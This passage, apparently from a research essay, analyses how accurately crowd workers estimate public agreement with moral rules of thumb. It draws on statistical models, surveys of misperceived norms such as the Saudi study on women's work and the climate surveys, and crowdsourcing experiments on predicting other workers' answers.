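Even by this average, a worker can score well without reading the rules. Suppose the true shares in a dataset have a mean of 85% and a standard deviation of 12 points. A worker who enters 85% for every rule has a typical error of 12 points, so each guess is worth about eight votes. Most rules in both datasets are probably popular, so any study of the guesses' accuracy should report how accurate a constant guess would be.

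### Why more guessers don't remove a shared bias

Averaging works well on errors that differ from worker to worker. Suppose that guesses of the same rule vary around their mean with standard deviation *s*, and that this mean is off by a bias *B*. The average of *N* independent guesses then has a squared error of

$$B^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

Adding more guessers shrinks only the second term. In both columns of the next table, a single guess about an evenly split rule has a typical error of 20 points. In the first column, all of that error is individual scatter. In the second, all guessers share a bias of 10 points, and the individual scatter is about 17 points (10² + 17² ≈ 20²).

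| Guesses averaged | Vote equivalent with no shared bias | Vote equivalent with a 10-point shared bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 16 |
| 10 | 63 | 19 |
| 50 | 313 | 24 |
| No limit | No limit | 25 |

With the shared bias, no number of guesses is worth more than 25 random votes, since 0.25/0.1² = 25. Five guesses are worth more than half that, and another 45 add only about eight votes.

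The model predicts a 10-point bias when supporters rate an evenly split rule and *c* is 0.2. Ziems and colleagues found about 15,000 duplicates among the Corpus's 114,000 rules, so some rules have ratings from several authors. Averaging those ratings would reduce the scatter but not the upward bias.

This is an instance of a general result. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with related errors are equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

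Surveys that use language models in place of people have the same problem. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, compare a model to a call centre with a fixed number of people, where each question goes to one of them at random. Calling a million times reveals what those people think on average, but nothing about what anyone else thinks.

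Huang and colleagues measure a model's error as the squared gap between the human and simulated shares, divided by the variance of a single simulated answer. This is nearly the inverse of the vote equivalent, though they set the number of people so that it holds for most questions, not just on average. Among eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o did best on US opinion surveys, where it was worth about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, each model was worth about 20 students or fewer.

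A researcher can correct a shared bias if it follows the same pattern on every rule. To do this, the researcher polls people on a sample of the rules, fits a line that relates guesses to true shares, and uses it to convert each guess into an estimated share. With *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, a supporter's guess averages 0.2 + 0.8*p*, so a guess of 60% becomes an estimate of 50%. The correction also divides the scatter by 0.8, which increases it from 17 points to about 21. It does not correct errors specific to one rule, such as a widespread but false belief that the neighbours hate blenders.

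### Five answers instead of a percentage

The model treats guesses as exact percentages, but Forbes and colleagues gave workers five answers to choose from, and the Moral Integrity Corpus used nearly the same ones. A worker who knows that exactly 60% of people agree with a rule still has to answer "~50%", so even a perfectly informed worker's guess is worth only 24 votes on this rule.

If 65% of people agree with a rule, the nearest answer is "75–90%". A researcher who codes that range by its midpoint, 82.5%, records an error of 17.5 points, which makes the guess about as accurate as a sample of seven votes. A rule that 60% agree with would be coded as 50%, so two rules that are actually 5 points apart would be 32.5 points apart in the dataset.

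Coarse answers add little error to the usual single guess, which is probably far off already. If shares are spread evenly between 37.5% and 62.5%, rounding them to 50% causes a typical error of about 7 points. Combined with an independent error of 20 points, the total is about 21 points. For a rule on which people are evenly split, the guess is then worth about 5.5 votes instead of about 6.

With answers this coarse, less certain workers can be more accurate as a group, because their individual errors lead some of them to choose the next answer. If fifty workers all know that the share is 60%, they all choose "~50%" and their average is 10 points too low. If their private guesses instead scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 15 points, some choose "75–90%" and a few choose "5–25%". Coded by midpoints, their average is about 62%.

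### When voters are an unrepresentative crowd

The vote equivalent assumes that the votes come from a random sample of the group. A dataset builder who can't afford a random sample might collect votes from the crowd workers who would otherwise be guessing. If a fraction *q* of that crowd agrees with the rule, more votes bring the measured fraction closer to *q*, not to *p*.

Mechanical Turk workers tend to be less religious and more educated than the general population, as Ziems and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose that 70% of the public, but only half of the workers, agree that "It is good to be involved in a community of faith". Counting the workers' votes gives about 50%, which is 20 points too low however many of them vote. With *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2, their mean guess is 66%, only 4 points too low. In general, when *a* = 0 and *b* + *c* = 1, the bias of the guesses is

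$$c(q - p)$$

or a fifth of the bias of the votes in this example. A single guess with a typical error of 20 points is then more accurate than any finite number of crowd votes. Rothschild and Wolfers likewise obtained accurate election forecasts from people's expectations even in extremely skewed samples.

This advantage depends on the workers knowing something about the public. If they guess from the opinions of people like themselves, their guesses follow *q* instead of *p*, and the mean guess is about 50%, which is no more accurate than the votes. The risk is greater for the Moral Integrity Corpus, whose workers were asked about the whole world.

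The model also treats *c* as constant, although experiments have found gaps that vary widely between topics. *c* is probably smaller for rules whose popularity is obvious, so the inflation for a rule like the one against hurting pets could be even less than the formula suggests, while contested rules could have more. For some values of *b*, a constant *c* also produces impossible guesses near the top of the scale. With *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, supporters of a rule with 90% support would have to guess 110%.

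### Why the labels alone can't reveal *c*

Even with many guesses and a good poll, randomly chosen workers' guesses can't show how large *c* is in these datasets, because their mean depends only on *a* and the sum *b* + *c*. With *a* = 0, workers who have *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.2 produce the same mean guess for every rule as workers who have *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. But if only supporters of an evenly split rule rated it, the first group's mean guess would be 10 points too high, while the second group's would be correct.

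The spread of the guesses is weak evidence about false consensus. The gap *c* between supporters' and opponents' guesses adds *c*²*p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, which is greatest on evenly split rules. With *c* = 0.2 and a scatter of 17 points from other causes, the standard deviation would rise from about 18 points at 90% support to 20 points at 50%. But workers may be less sure how popular a contested rule is, which would produce the same pattern without false consensus.

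The Moral Integrity Corpus allows a rougher check, because three outsiders rated each rule in addition to its author. Suppose authors guess 82% on average and outsiders guess 76%. If all the authors agree with their rules and the outsiders' average is correct, *c*(1 − 0.76) = 0.06, so *c* is 0.25. Both assumptions are doubtful, and authors might also overestimate agreement with a rule because they wrote it.

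If workers report their own judgement, this guesswork is unnecessary. On any one rule, *a* + *bp* is the same for everyone, so subtracting the opponents' mean guess from the supporters' leaves *c*, even if nobody knows the true share. With fifty workers evenly split and a scatter of 17 points, the standard error of that difference for a single rule is about 5 points, and it falls quickly when a researcher averages over many rules. On all 40 of Krueger and Clement's personality statements, students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than students who disagreed. A researcher needs the true shares only for the next step, measuring how far the guesses are from them.

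## Surveys that compare perceived and actual agreement

To measure how far guesses are from true shares, a researcher has to ask people both what they think and what they expect others to think. Surveys have done this for topics ranging from the meanings of words to women's employment. These surveys don't use rules from Social Chemistry 101 or the Moral Integrity Corpus, so their results may not fully apply to annotators.

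### Everyday norms

The closest match to rules of thumb is research on how appropriate people find ordinary behaviours in particular situations. In January 2023, 555 US adults rated, from 0 to 9, the appropriateness of behaviours such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Each person rated 50 of 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) measured how far each person's ratings were from the group's averages.

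Only two of the 555 people came within 0.75 points on average, and only about 4% came within 0.95 points, roughly a tenth of the scale. The typical person was probably off by about 1.6 points, judging from the spread of the ratings. The average for a typical scenario had a standard error of 0.32 with about 40 ratings, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points, and the average distance from the mean in a normal distribution is 0.8 standard deviations.

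However, these people were giving their own ratings, not predicting the average. Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because people who rate appropriateness are reporting their perception of a shared norm more than a personal preference. This is partly right, but people can tell a shared norm from their own preference. *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* treats such ratings as ideas about how one should behave, as distinct from expectations of what others will do. A heavy sleeper who sees nothing wrong with running a blender at 5am could, if asked, predict the average rating much more accurately than their own rating suggests.

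In another respect, the design overstates people's accuracy. It defines the correct answer as the average of everyone's own ratings, so the group as a whole can't be wrong, whereas guesses about other people can all be wrong in the same direction.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* covers a similarly mundane topic, the meanings of words for animals and politicians. Participants answered questions and estimated how many others would agree with them. They estimated about two thirds whether almost nobody agreed or 80% did. Their estimates rose reliably only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared.

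By Dawes's argument, someone who knows only their own answer should also guess two thirds. Like the workers who rated their own rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus, these participants were always estimating agreement with themselves. If those workers guessed this way, their labels could be used to identify nearly universal rules, but not to tell a rule with 30% support from one with 70%. The workers probably do somewhat better than this, since people have seen others react to noise and rudeness far more often than they have compared their concepts of a whale.

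### When most people misjudge the majority

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a well-known case of pluralistic ignorance in Saudi Arabia. In Riyadh, 500 married men aged 18 to 35 attended sessions of about 30 men from the same area. Each man responded anonymously to the statement "In my opinion, women should be allowed to work outside the home." He then estimated how many of the others in the room agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. Overall, 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%. Although the men were acquainted with about half of the others in the room, 72% guessed too low.

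The average of all the guesses was 24 points off. By the vote-equivalent formula, it estimated the share about as accurately as asking two randomly chosen men in the room for their own opinions (0.87 × 0.13 / 0.24² ≈ 2).

In a national survey of about 1,500 young married men, support was 82% and the average guess was about 25 points lower. In a third survey, of 703 men in 2020, support was 84% and the average guess was 56%.

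Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether the men had guessed other men's views correctly but lied about their own. They gave half of the national sample a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on women's work. By comparing responses to lists with and without the statement on women's work, they estimated 80% support, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly. Men also gave similar estimates whether they were asked about other men's answers or other men's true opinions.

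The Riyadh data also contain a false consensus effect. Supporters guessed that 18.7 of the other 29 men agreed, or 64%, while opponents guessed 13.4, or 46%. This 18-point gap is similar to those in the laboratory experiments. But even supporters underestimated agreement by more than 20 points. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, a shared underestimate like this could cancel or outweigh the inflation from workers rating their own rules.

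The result depends on the exact question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The survey largely reproduced the underestimation on the original questions, but found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's employment affects the family. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that Saudis underestimate support for every liberal view about working women.

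Similar errors occur outside Saudi Arabia. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average estimate was 43%, and every country's average estimate was too low. Some of that gap may reflect sensible doubt about whether others would pay, since saying yes to an interviewer didn't commit anyone to paying. The item most like a moral rule, that people in one's country should try to fight global warming, had 86% support, but the interviewers didn't ask anyone to estimate that figure.

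*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* reports that every demographic group it examined underestimated support by at least 20 points, so choosing different annotators wouldn't remove the error. Very liberal people underestimated support by 22 points and very conservative people by 33, which looks like false consensus on top of a shared error. Education made almost no difference. People with doctorates underestimated support by 27 points, and those who had finished 12 years of school without a diploma by 28.

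Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, collected 434 beliefs about other people from 81 papers. They counted a person as correct if the guess was within half a standard deviation of the truth. By this measure, a majority of people were correct on only 20% of the beliefs. However, if the standard deviation is that of the guesses, the measure would count most people as wrong even without any shared error, because only 38% of unbiased, normally distributed guesses fall that close to the truth.

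The direction of the errors is better evidence. For almost half of the beliefs, people who erred on one side of the truth outnumbered those on the other by more than 2.5 to 1, and the errors were roughly symmetrical for only about a tenth. Averaging more guesses doesn't cancel one-sided errors like these. Paying people for accurate guesses didn't systematically improve them either. But Bursztyn and Yang warn that researchers may be more likely to publish a study if it finds a misperception, so the typical belief is probably more accurate than the typical belief in a published study.

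### Judging the public by people one knows

One of the two main explanations for such errors that don't depend on the topic is in *A Sampling Model of Social Judgment*, by Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp. In their model, people recall members of their social circle and treat them as a sample of the wider population. Because circles differ, some people can overestimate how common their own position is while others underestimate it. *Social Sampling Explains Apparent Biases in Judgments of Social Environments* uses the same idea to explain why people in a large national sample thought others were worse off than they were on most characteristics, but better off on some.

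A simplified version of this account leads straight back to the model of one guess. Suppose a fraction *h* of each person's circle shares their view of a rule because friends tend to be alike, and the rest of the circle is a random sample of the public. If *p* is the true share of supporters, a supporter's circle contains *h* + (1 − *h*)*p* supporters and an opponent's contains (1 − *h*)*p*. Someone who reports the share in their circle therefore guesses

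$$g = (1-h)p + hy$$

where *y* is 1 for a supporter and 0 for an opponent. This is the earlier model with *a* = 0, *b* = 1 − *h* and *c* = *h*, so the false consensus effect is as large as the extra similarity among friends. The errors of supporters and opponents again cancel across the whole public.

If people generalise from their surroundings, they should do worse when asked about larger and more distant populations. Eminente, Olsson and colleagues (2026) asked Americans about the size of communities of people of colour in their neighbourhood, city, state and country, and found that people were more likely to overestimate at each larger scale. People of colour also overestimated the size of their own group more often. This suggests that annotators for the Moral Integrity Corpus, who were asked about agreement "(globally)", may have guessed poorly, since nobody's acquaintances represent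 the world's population.

Olsson, Galesic and Bruine de Bruin report in *Social Sampling for Judgments and Predictions of Societal Trends* that asking people about their social circles predicts elections better than asking them how they intend to vote. A dataset builder could similarly ask workers what share of the people they know would agree with a rule. The answers would describe the workers' circles, so the workers would still need to be a reasonably representative sample.

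This account is weakest in assuming that people know what their friends think and do. *Socializing social sampling models* compared students' perceptions of their acquaintances with the acquaintances' own reports. The two differed by more than 10 percentage points per answer category on average, and for a typical behaviour the correlation was only 0.13. The students did believe that their acquaintances resembled the wider population, which fits the account, but they could equally have applied one general impression of students to both. The correlation may also be low partly because groups of friends among similar students may not differ much.

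The Saudi men must also have misjudged the opinions of people they knew. If every man had known his acquaintances' opinions and generalised from them, the errors of supporters and opponents would have cancelled out, and the average guess would have been close to 87%. Many of the men apparently had little information about those opinions. In the 2020 survey, 59% said they rarely or very rarely discussed with male friends and relatives whether women should be allowed to work outside the home. Men who very rarely discussed it underestimated support by 40 points on average, compared with 4 points for men who discussed it very often.

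Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the causation behind this correlation could also run the other way. A man who expects disapproval may avoid the subject.

### Pulling estimates toward the middle

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) offers the other explanation. When people are unsure of a proportion, they adjust their answer toward what they would expect of such proportions in general, which psychologists call *rescaling*. This is reasonable, because an extreme impression is often partly due to chance. But it makes people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, even if they have seen an unbiased sample.

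A common version of the account works with odds. If 80% of people agree with a rule, the odds of agreement are 4 to 1. The guess *g* is a compromise between the true share *p* and a prior expectation *m*, taken on the logarithms of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = \gamma\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + (1-\gamma)\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$$

The weight γ is 1 for someone who is certain of the share and 0 for someone who has no idea. If the expectation is 50%, the last term is zero and every guess moves toward 50%. In a 2014 poll covering 14 countries, average estimates of the sizes of groups such as immigrants were typically off by 17 percentage points, or 6 after allowing for rescaling.

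Polls of Americans by YouGov show how strong the pull can be. On average, respondents estimated that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian, 29% bisexual and 21% transgender, when the true figures were 3%, 4% and 0.6%. With γ = 1/4 and an expectation of 50%, the formula gives 30%, 31% and 22%. Applying the same numbers to the surveys of opinion gives the following:

| Survey | Actual share | Rescaling predicts | Average estimate |
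| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riyadh sessions, women's work | 87% | 62% | 63% |
| Saudi national survey, women's work | 82% | 59% | 57% |
| Saudi survey of 2020, women's work | 84% | 60% | 56% |
| 125 countries, giving 1% of income | 69% | 55% | 43% |

The Saudi gaps are therefore about as large as one would expect if the men were simply as unsure of other men's opinions as Americans are of the size of sexual minorities. So a large underestimate of a popular opinion doesn't by itself show that people hold a specific false belief about it. The taboo could still matter, since it could be why the men were unsure. The comparison is rough, because the weight comes from three groups whose sizes people misjudge badly, and it would probably be closer to 1 for more familiar groups.

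A pull toward 50% can't explain the climate result, because it can shrink a majority but can't turn it into a minority. To get from 69% to 43% with the same weight, people would have to start from an expectation of about 34%, which is already pessimistic about their fellow citizens. The Saudi men who very rarely discussed women's work also seem to have mistaken a majority for a minority, if their own support was near the sample's 84%.

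In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) make a similar objection using experiments with faces. When 45% of the faces people saw were Black, their average estimate was above 50%. If their estimates had only been pulled toward a plausible expectation for a minority, the average should have stayed below 50%. When 25% of the faces belonged to the minority, people overestimated Black minorities more than White ones. Kardosh and Sklar accept that rescaling contributes to survey answers, but conclude that minorities also stand out in perception and memory. The same could happen with opinions, since people remember a complaint more easily than silence.

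If people rescale their guesses toward 50%, their guesses should also be most accurate when opinion is evenly split. Bursztyn and Yang did not find that guesses were more accurate near the midpoint. Their comparison is weak evidence against rescaling because it mixes very different topics, for which people may have different expectations. Still, it suggests that a single pull toward 50% isn't the whole explanation.

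For rules of thumb, the two accounts differ most at the top of the scale. The table uses *h* = 0.2 for the circles and an expectation of 50% for rescaling:

| True share | Circle: supporters | Circle: opponents | Circle: average | Rescaling, γ = 1/2 | Rescaling, γ = 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 80% | 60% | 75% | 63% | 57% |
| 95% | 96% | 76% | 95% | 81% | 68% |

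When support for a rule is near 50%, the average guess is correct under both accounts, but supporters and opponents guess differently only under the social-circle account. When support is near 95%, most guesses are nearly perfect under the social-circle account, because almost everyone is a supporter, while under the rescaling account both groups guess too low. Researchers could therefore distinguish the two accounts by recording both votes and guesses on very popular rules. In the Riyadh data, supporters' and opponents' guesses differed by 18 points and both groups guessed well below the true share, so neither account is likely to be sufficient alone.

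### Which rules are more popular, and how popular they are

Someone who guesses 55%, 60% and 65% for three rules with 75%, 85% and 95% support ranks the rules correctly but underestimates support for all three. Their *ranking accuracy* is perfect, but their *level accuracy* is poor. Researchers usually measure ranking accuracy with a correlation and level accuracy with the average error in points. A good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. Strimling and colleagues found that the language model with the best correlation didn't have the smallest error.

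In the climate survey, average estimates and actual shares had a correlation of 0.73 across the 125 countries, so people in countries with more willing contributors generally expected more of them. But the estimates were 26 points too low on average. This gap had a standard deviation of about 9 points between countries, so adding 26 points to every country's estimate would reduce the typical error from about 27 points to 9. For a share of 69%, each country's average guess would then be about as accurate as a count of 28 random votes, compared with about three before the correction.

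This correction requires a count of the actual answers, and it worked on averages of many people's guesses. Most agreement labels in the moral datasets are single guesses, and their ranking is less reliable.

Under the social-circle account, the order of two rules can depend on who rates each one. With *h* = 0.2, a supporter of a rule with 50% support guesses 60%, while an opponent of a rule with 70% support guesses 56%, so the less popular rule gets the higher label.

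Rescaling alone preserves the order of the guesses, but it moves them closer together, so random errors can more easily reverse their order. With γ = 1/4, rules with 50% and 95% support get guesses of 50% and 68% on average. If individual guesses vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 17 points, one guess for each rule will put the two rules in the right order about 77% of the time, compared with about 97% without rescaling.

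A researcher who wants to find the thousand most contested rules in a dataset needs only an accurate ranking, but anyone who reports that 80% of people accept a rule needs the level to be right. The word-meaning study suggests that even the ranking could fail in the middle of the scale, where a researcher would look for moral disagreement. Participants' estimates stayed near two thirds as actual agreement ranged from almost none to 80%.

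### Whether this applies to kitchen appliances

People have reasons to hide their views on women's employment and climate change, or to suspect that others are hiding theirs. But they risk little by complaining about a noisy blender in a shared flat. They also see how others react to noise, queue-jumping and bad manners all the time, so they should have better evidence of what others think about such behaviour than Saudi men had about women's work.

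Some evidence suggests that people know more about ordinary facts. In *Unobtrusive measures of prejudice*, Furnham, Arnulf and Robinson (2021) had just over 600 adults make 25 estimates about the population of Great Britain. Participants were reasonably accurate about car ownership, voting and vegetarianism, but greatly overestimated the numbers of gay people, Muslims and people born abroad. The result for vegetarians is especially useful because simple rescaling would predict a large overestimate for such a small group. But moral opinions are usually harder to observe than what people eat and drive.

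Other evidence suggests that people misjudge proportions even on mundane topics. YouGov's polls asked about pet owners and left-handed people as well as politically charged groups, and estimates for small groups were generally too high. YouGov's experiment with 3,906 Americans in spring 2025, which asked about pet and car owners among others, had similar results. Participants in the word-meaning study thought that two thirds of people agreed with them, though they had no political reason to think so.

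People can also leave everyday opinions unspoken because they have no reason to voice them, rather than out of fear. Those who don't mind a blender running at 5am, for example, have nothing to complain about. Guesses of agreement based on complaints would be too high for a rule that calls the noise rude and too low for "It's okay to run a blender at 5am", so a single correction for all rules wouldn't work.

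The direction of the error also depends on what annotators expect before they read a rule. Someone who answers a single survey question might plausibly expect 50% agreement. But a worker who labels hundreds of rules will notice that most are bland and popular, and may start to expect about 85%. With γ = 1/2, this worker guesses 91% for a rule with 95% support, but 70% for a rule that splits the public evenly. The nearest available answer to 70% is "75–90%", so the dataset records one of its most contested rules as a common belief.

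## Crowdsourcing experiments that ask workers to predict other workers

A dataset builder needs to know whether guesses take less work than counting votes, and how accurate they are. Chung, Song and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (2019), using photographs of faces. Some crowd workers rated how positive or negative each person's emotion was on a five-step scale, while others predicted the ratings other workers would give.

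### Ticking every answer that others would choose

Chung and colleagues chose the 40 most ambiguous photographs from a set of 2,052. To find out how opinion on each one really split, they collected single answers from 500 workers until every photograph had 50 answers. They discarded answers from workers who misread obviously happy or unhappy faces, and answers that contradicted the worker's written reason.

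Another 1,960 workers then labelled five photographs each, in one of eight formats. In four of the formats, workers gave their own view, and in the other four they imagined 100 crowd workers and estimated their answers. Either way, a worker picked one answer, ticked every plausible answer, ranked the plausible answers, or divided 100 tokens among the five answers.

The researchers scored the formats by how much weight would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn a worker's answer into the real distribution. Suppose 60% of people rate running a blender at 5am "bad" and 40% rate it "okay", one step away. A worker who picks only "bad" has an error of 0.4, because 40% of the weight has to move one step. A worker who ticks both answers has an error of 0.1, because each answer gets 50% of the weight and 10% has to move one step.

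The most accurate individual responses came from workers who ticked every answer they thought others would choose. Six of these responses significantly outperformed ten ordinary votes and took 21.4% less time in total. Using 40% fewer workers did not save 40% of the time because each response took about 31% longer than a vote. When workers instead ticked every answer they themselves found plausible, eight responses were needed to outperform ten votes, which saved only 3.2% of the time.

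Most of the gap between 21.4% and 3.2% seems to come from letting workers give more than one answer, rather than from asking them to predict others. When Chung and colleagues gave every format the time needed for four ordinary votes, both versions of the ticking format beat single answers, with no significant difference between own views and predictions. Once they averaged three or more responses, predicting others made no significant difference in any format. Workers who predicted the single most common answer did no better than workers who voted.

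The advantage also holds only for small numbers of responses. With ten or more per photograph, most formats were about equally accurate. With many more, ordinary votes should be the most accurate, because the target itself consists of votes. A large enough count of votes must converge on that target, but equally weighted ticks need not.

### Why finer answers didn't help

Rankings and tokens took longer to collect than ordinary votes, and neither format did better for the same total time. This surprised the researchers because a worker with 100 tokens can express the exact distribution.

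The workers who distributed tokens went wrong in deciding how many each answer should get. They were about as good as the others at identifying which answers people would give, and their order of popularity matched the real one about as well as the rankings did (average correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 among workers predicting others).

Chung and colleagues measured how concentrated the tokens were with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all five answers get equal weight and 0.8 if one answer gets every token. The average was 0.62, roughly the result of giving three answers 65, 25 and 10 tokens. The coefficient hardly changed with how divided the crowd really was, rising by only 0.09 on the fitted line for each rise of 1 in the crowd's actual coefficient. Workers therefore made opinion look too concentrated on the most divisive faces and would make it look too even on the clearest ones.

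Asking what exact percentage of people accept a moral rule is a token task with two answers, so it probably has the same weakness. That supports Forbes and colleagues' decision to offer coarse ranges. But the ticking format doesn't suit a yes-or-no question either, because a worker can only tick "agree", "disagree" or both, which means guessing 100%, 0% or 50%. It would work better with a scale from "very bad" to "very good", on which workers could tick every rating they expect many people to give. In the face experiment, the richer formats helped most when the crowd was most divided, and those are the cases where moral datasets most need improvement.

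Chung and colleagues warn that their results apply when people disagree because the material is ambiguous, not because of personal bias or missing expertise. Vague wording causes some moral disagreement, but people disagree about gambling mostly because they have different values. Holding a strong view may also make it harder to take someone else's perspective.

### Six annotators instead of fifty-one

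Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used a longer form, and the time saving disappeared. They asked 248 people to label 1,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard image set with ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Participants named the most likely category and its probability, could do the same for a second category, and ticked every category that was definitely wrong. The instructions also asked them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond.

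About six people labelled each picture. An earlier project had collected about 51 ordinary votes on each picture, and image classifiers trained on either set of labels performed about equally well. But a response took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote. Six responses therefore took 192 seconds per picture and 51 votes took about 92, not counting the voters' training. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear advantage when they account for time.

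Collins and colleagues trained classifiers as if participants had named only the two most likely categories, without probabilities. They estimate that collecting these answers from six people would take 77 seconds per picture. The classifiers did slightly worse on most measures, but the differences were well within the margins of error. As with the faces, the probabilities seem to have added little to the choice of plausible answers.

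The experiment can't show whether imagining 100 workers helped, because every participant received that instruction. There is also reason to expect less from the instruction on moral rules. If a picture is so blurred that an annotator can't tell a frog from a bird, other people will probably be split too, so the annotator's own doubt is a good guide to how much the crowd disagrees. But someone can be certain that gambling is wrong in a country where half the population disagrees, and an annotator who based an estimate on that certainty would greatly overestimate agreement.

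### Predicting what another party finds offensive

Political speech is closer to the moral case, because people often disagree about it when their values differ. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues collected labels for 2,310 YouTube comments on American news videos. They planned for 20 annotators per comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Annotators rated how offensive they found the comment and predicted how offensive each of the other two groups would find it. Labelling on behalf of another group is called *vicarious annotation*.

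The researchers used Cohen's kappa to compare the majority prediction for a group with that group's own majority label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table also includes the alternative of ignoring the predictions and using the predictors' own labels.

| Predictors and target group | General comments: own labels | General comments: predictions | Abortion: own labels | Abortion: predictions |
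| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans for Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Independents for Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Democrats for Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Independents for Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Democrats for Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Republicans for Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

On general comments, predictions matched the target group about as well as the predictors' own labels did. On comments about abortion, predictions did worse than own labels in all six cases. Independents and Republicans largely agreed about which of these comments were offensive, but each group seems to have underestimated how similar the other was. On comments about guns, every figure for both predictions and own labels was between −0.04 and 0.04.

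Predictors can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Republicans' and Independents' predictions of what Democrats would find offensive about abortion agreed with a kappa of 0.57, far higher than for any other pair of predictions or of groups' own labels on that topic. Yet neither group's predictions matched the Democrats' answers better than chance.

These low figures probably exaggerate how badly the groups understand each other. When a group is divided, the majority among six or seven of its members depends partly on chance, so even a worker who knew exactly how the group was split would often predict it wrong. Kappa can also be close to zero even when two sets of labels mostly match, if nearly every comment gets the same label.

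It isn't clear which group predicts best. Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans are the worst predictors. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, analysed the same collection without separating the topics and found that Democrats were. They calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the most popular prediction and the target group's most popular answer:

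| Target group | Predictors | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.354 |
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.247 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.353 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.330 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.323 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.268 |

Pandita and colleagues suggest that a project with little money could use Independents to approximate both parties. That seems premature, since on general comments alone Democrats predicted Republicans' ratings slightly better than Independents did. The differences between predictors are also small compared with the differences between individuals. Two Democrats' own ratings of the same comment had an alpha of 0.176, while a Democrat's rating and an Independent's prediction of it scored 0.183 on a closely related measure.

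Even a perfect vicarious label of this kind wouldn't show what share of a group agrees, because a comment that offends 60% of Democrats and one that offends 95% would both be labeled "offensive".

### Scoring people with a truth serum

Other methods ask each person for both an own answer and a prediction. Dražen Prelec introduced the *Bayesian truth serum* in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, used a version in which a person who gives answer *j* scores

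$$\ln\frac{x_j}{y_j} + \sum_k x_k \ln\frac{P_k}{x_k}$$

Here *x*ₖ is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *P*ₖ is the share that this person predicted for it, and *y*ⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer *j*. The logarithm before the plus sign is the *information score*, which is positive if an answer is more common than people predicted. The sum is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

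In an invented example, four out of ten workers say that running a blender at 5am is rude and predict that 70% of workers will say so. The other six say it isn't rude and predict an even split. The geometric mean of the predictions is 57% for "rude" and 41% for "not rude", so "not rude", at 60% of the answers, is much more common than predicted.

| Worker's answer and prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
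| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Rude", predicts 70% rude | ln(0.40/0.57) = −0.36 | −0.19 | −0.55 |
| "Not rude", predicts 50% rude | ln(0.60/0.41) = 0.39 | −0.02 | 0.37 |

The four workers lose points despite answering honestly, but they couldn't have foreseen that. The method depends on people treating their own view as evidence about others. By Dawes's argument, people who do this should expect their own true answer to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. If everyone else is honest, an honest answer therefore has the highest expected score.

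Frank and colleagues tested the serum on Mechanical Turk with tasks that tempted people to lie. In one, workers flipped a coin five times in private and earned a cent for each head they reported. Among about 2,000 workers without the serum, 43% of the reported flips were tails. Among about 1,800 who knew that an algorithm would judge their honesty and that its judgment could earn them a bonus, 47% were tails, closing more than half of the gap to the expected 50%.

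Knowing about the scoring algorithm may have been enough to make these workers more honest, since they never saw their scores. In a similar test with dice, workers who saw the scores for each possible answer weren't significantly more honest than workers who only knew about the algorithm. Frank and colleagues also note that everyone in their experiments gained from the same lie, and that the serum might perform differently on an issue where Democrats and Republicans are biased in opposite directions.

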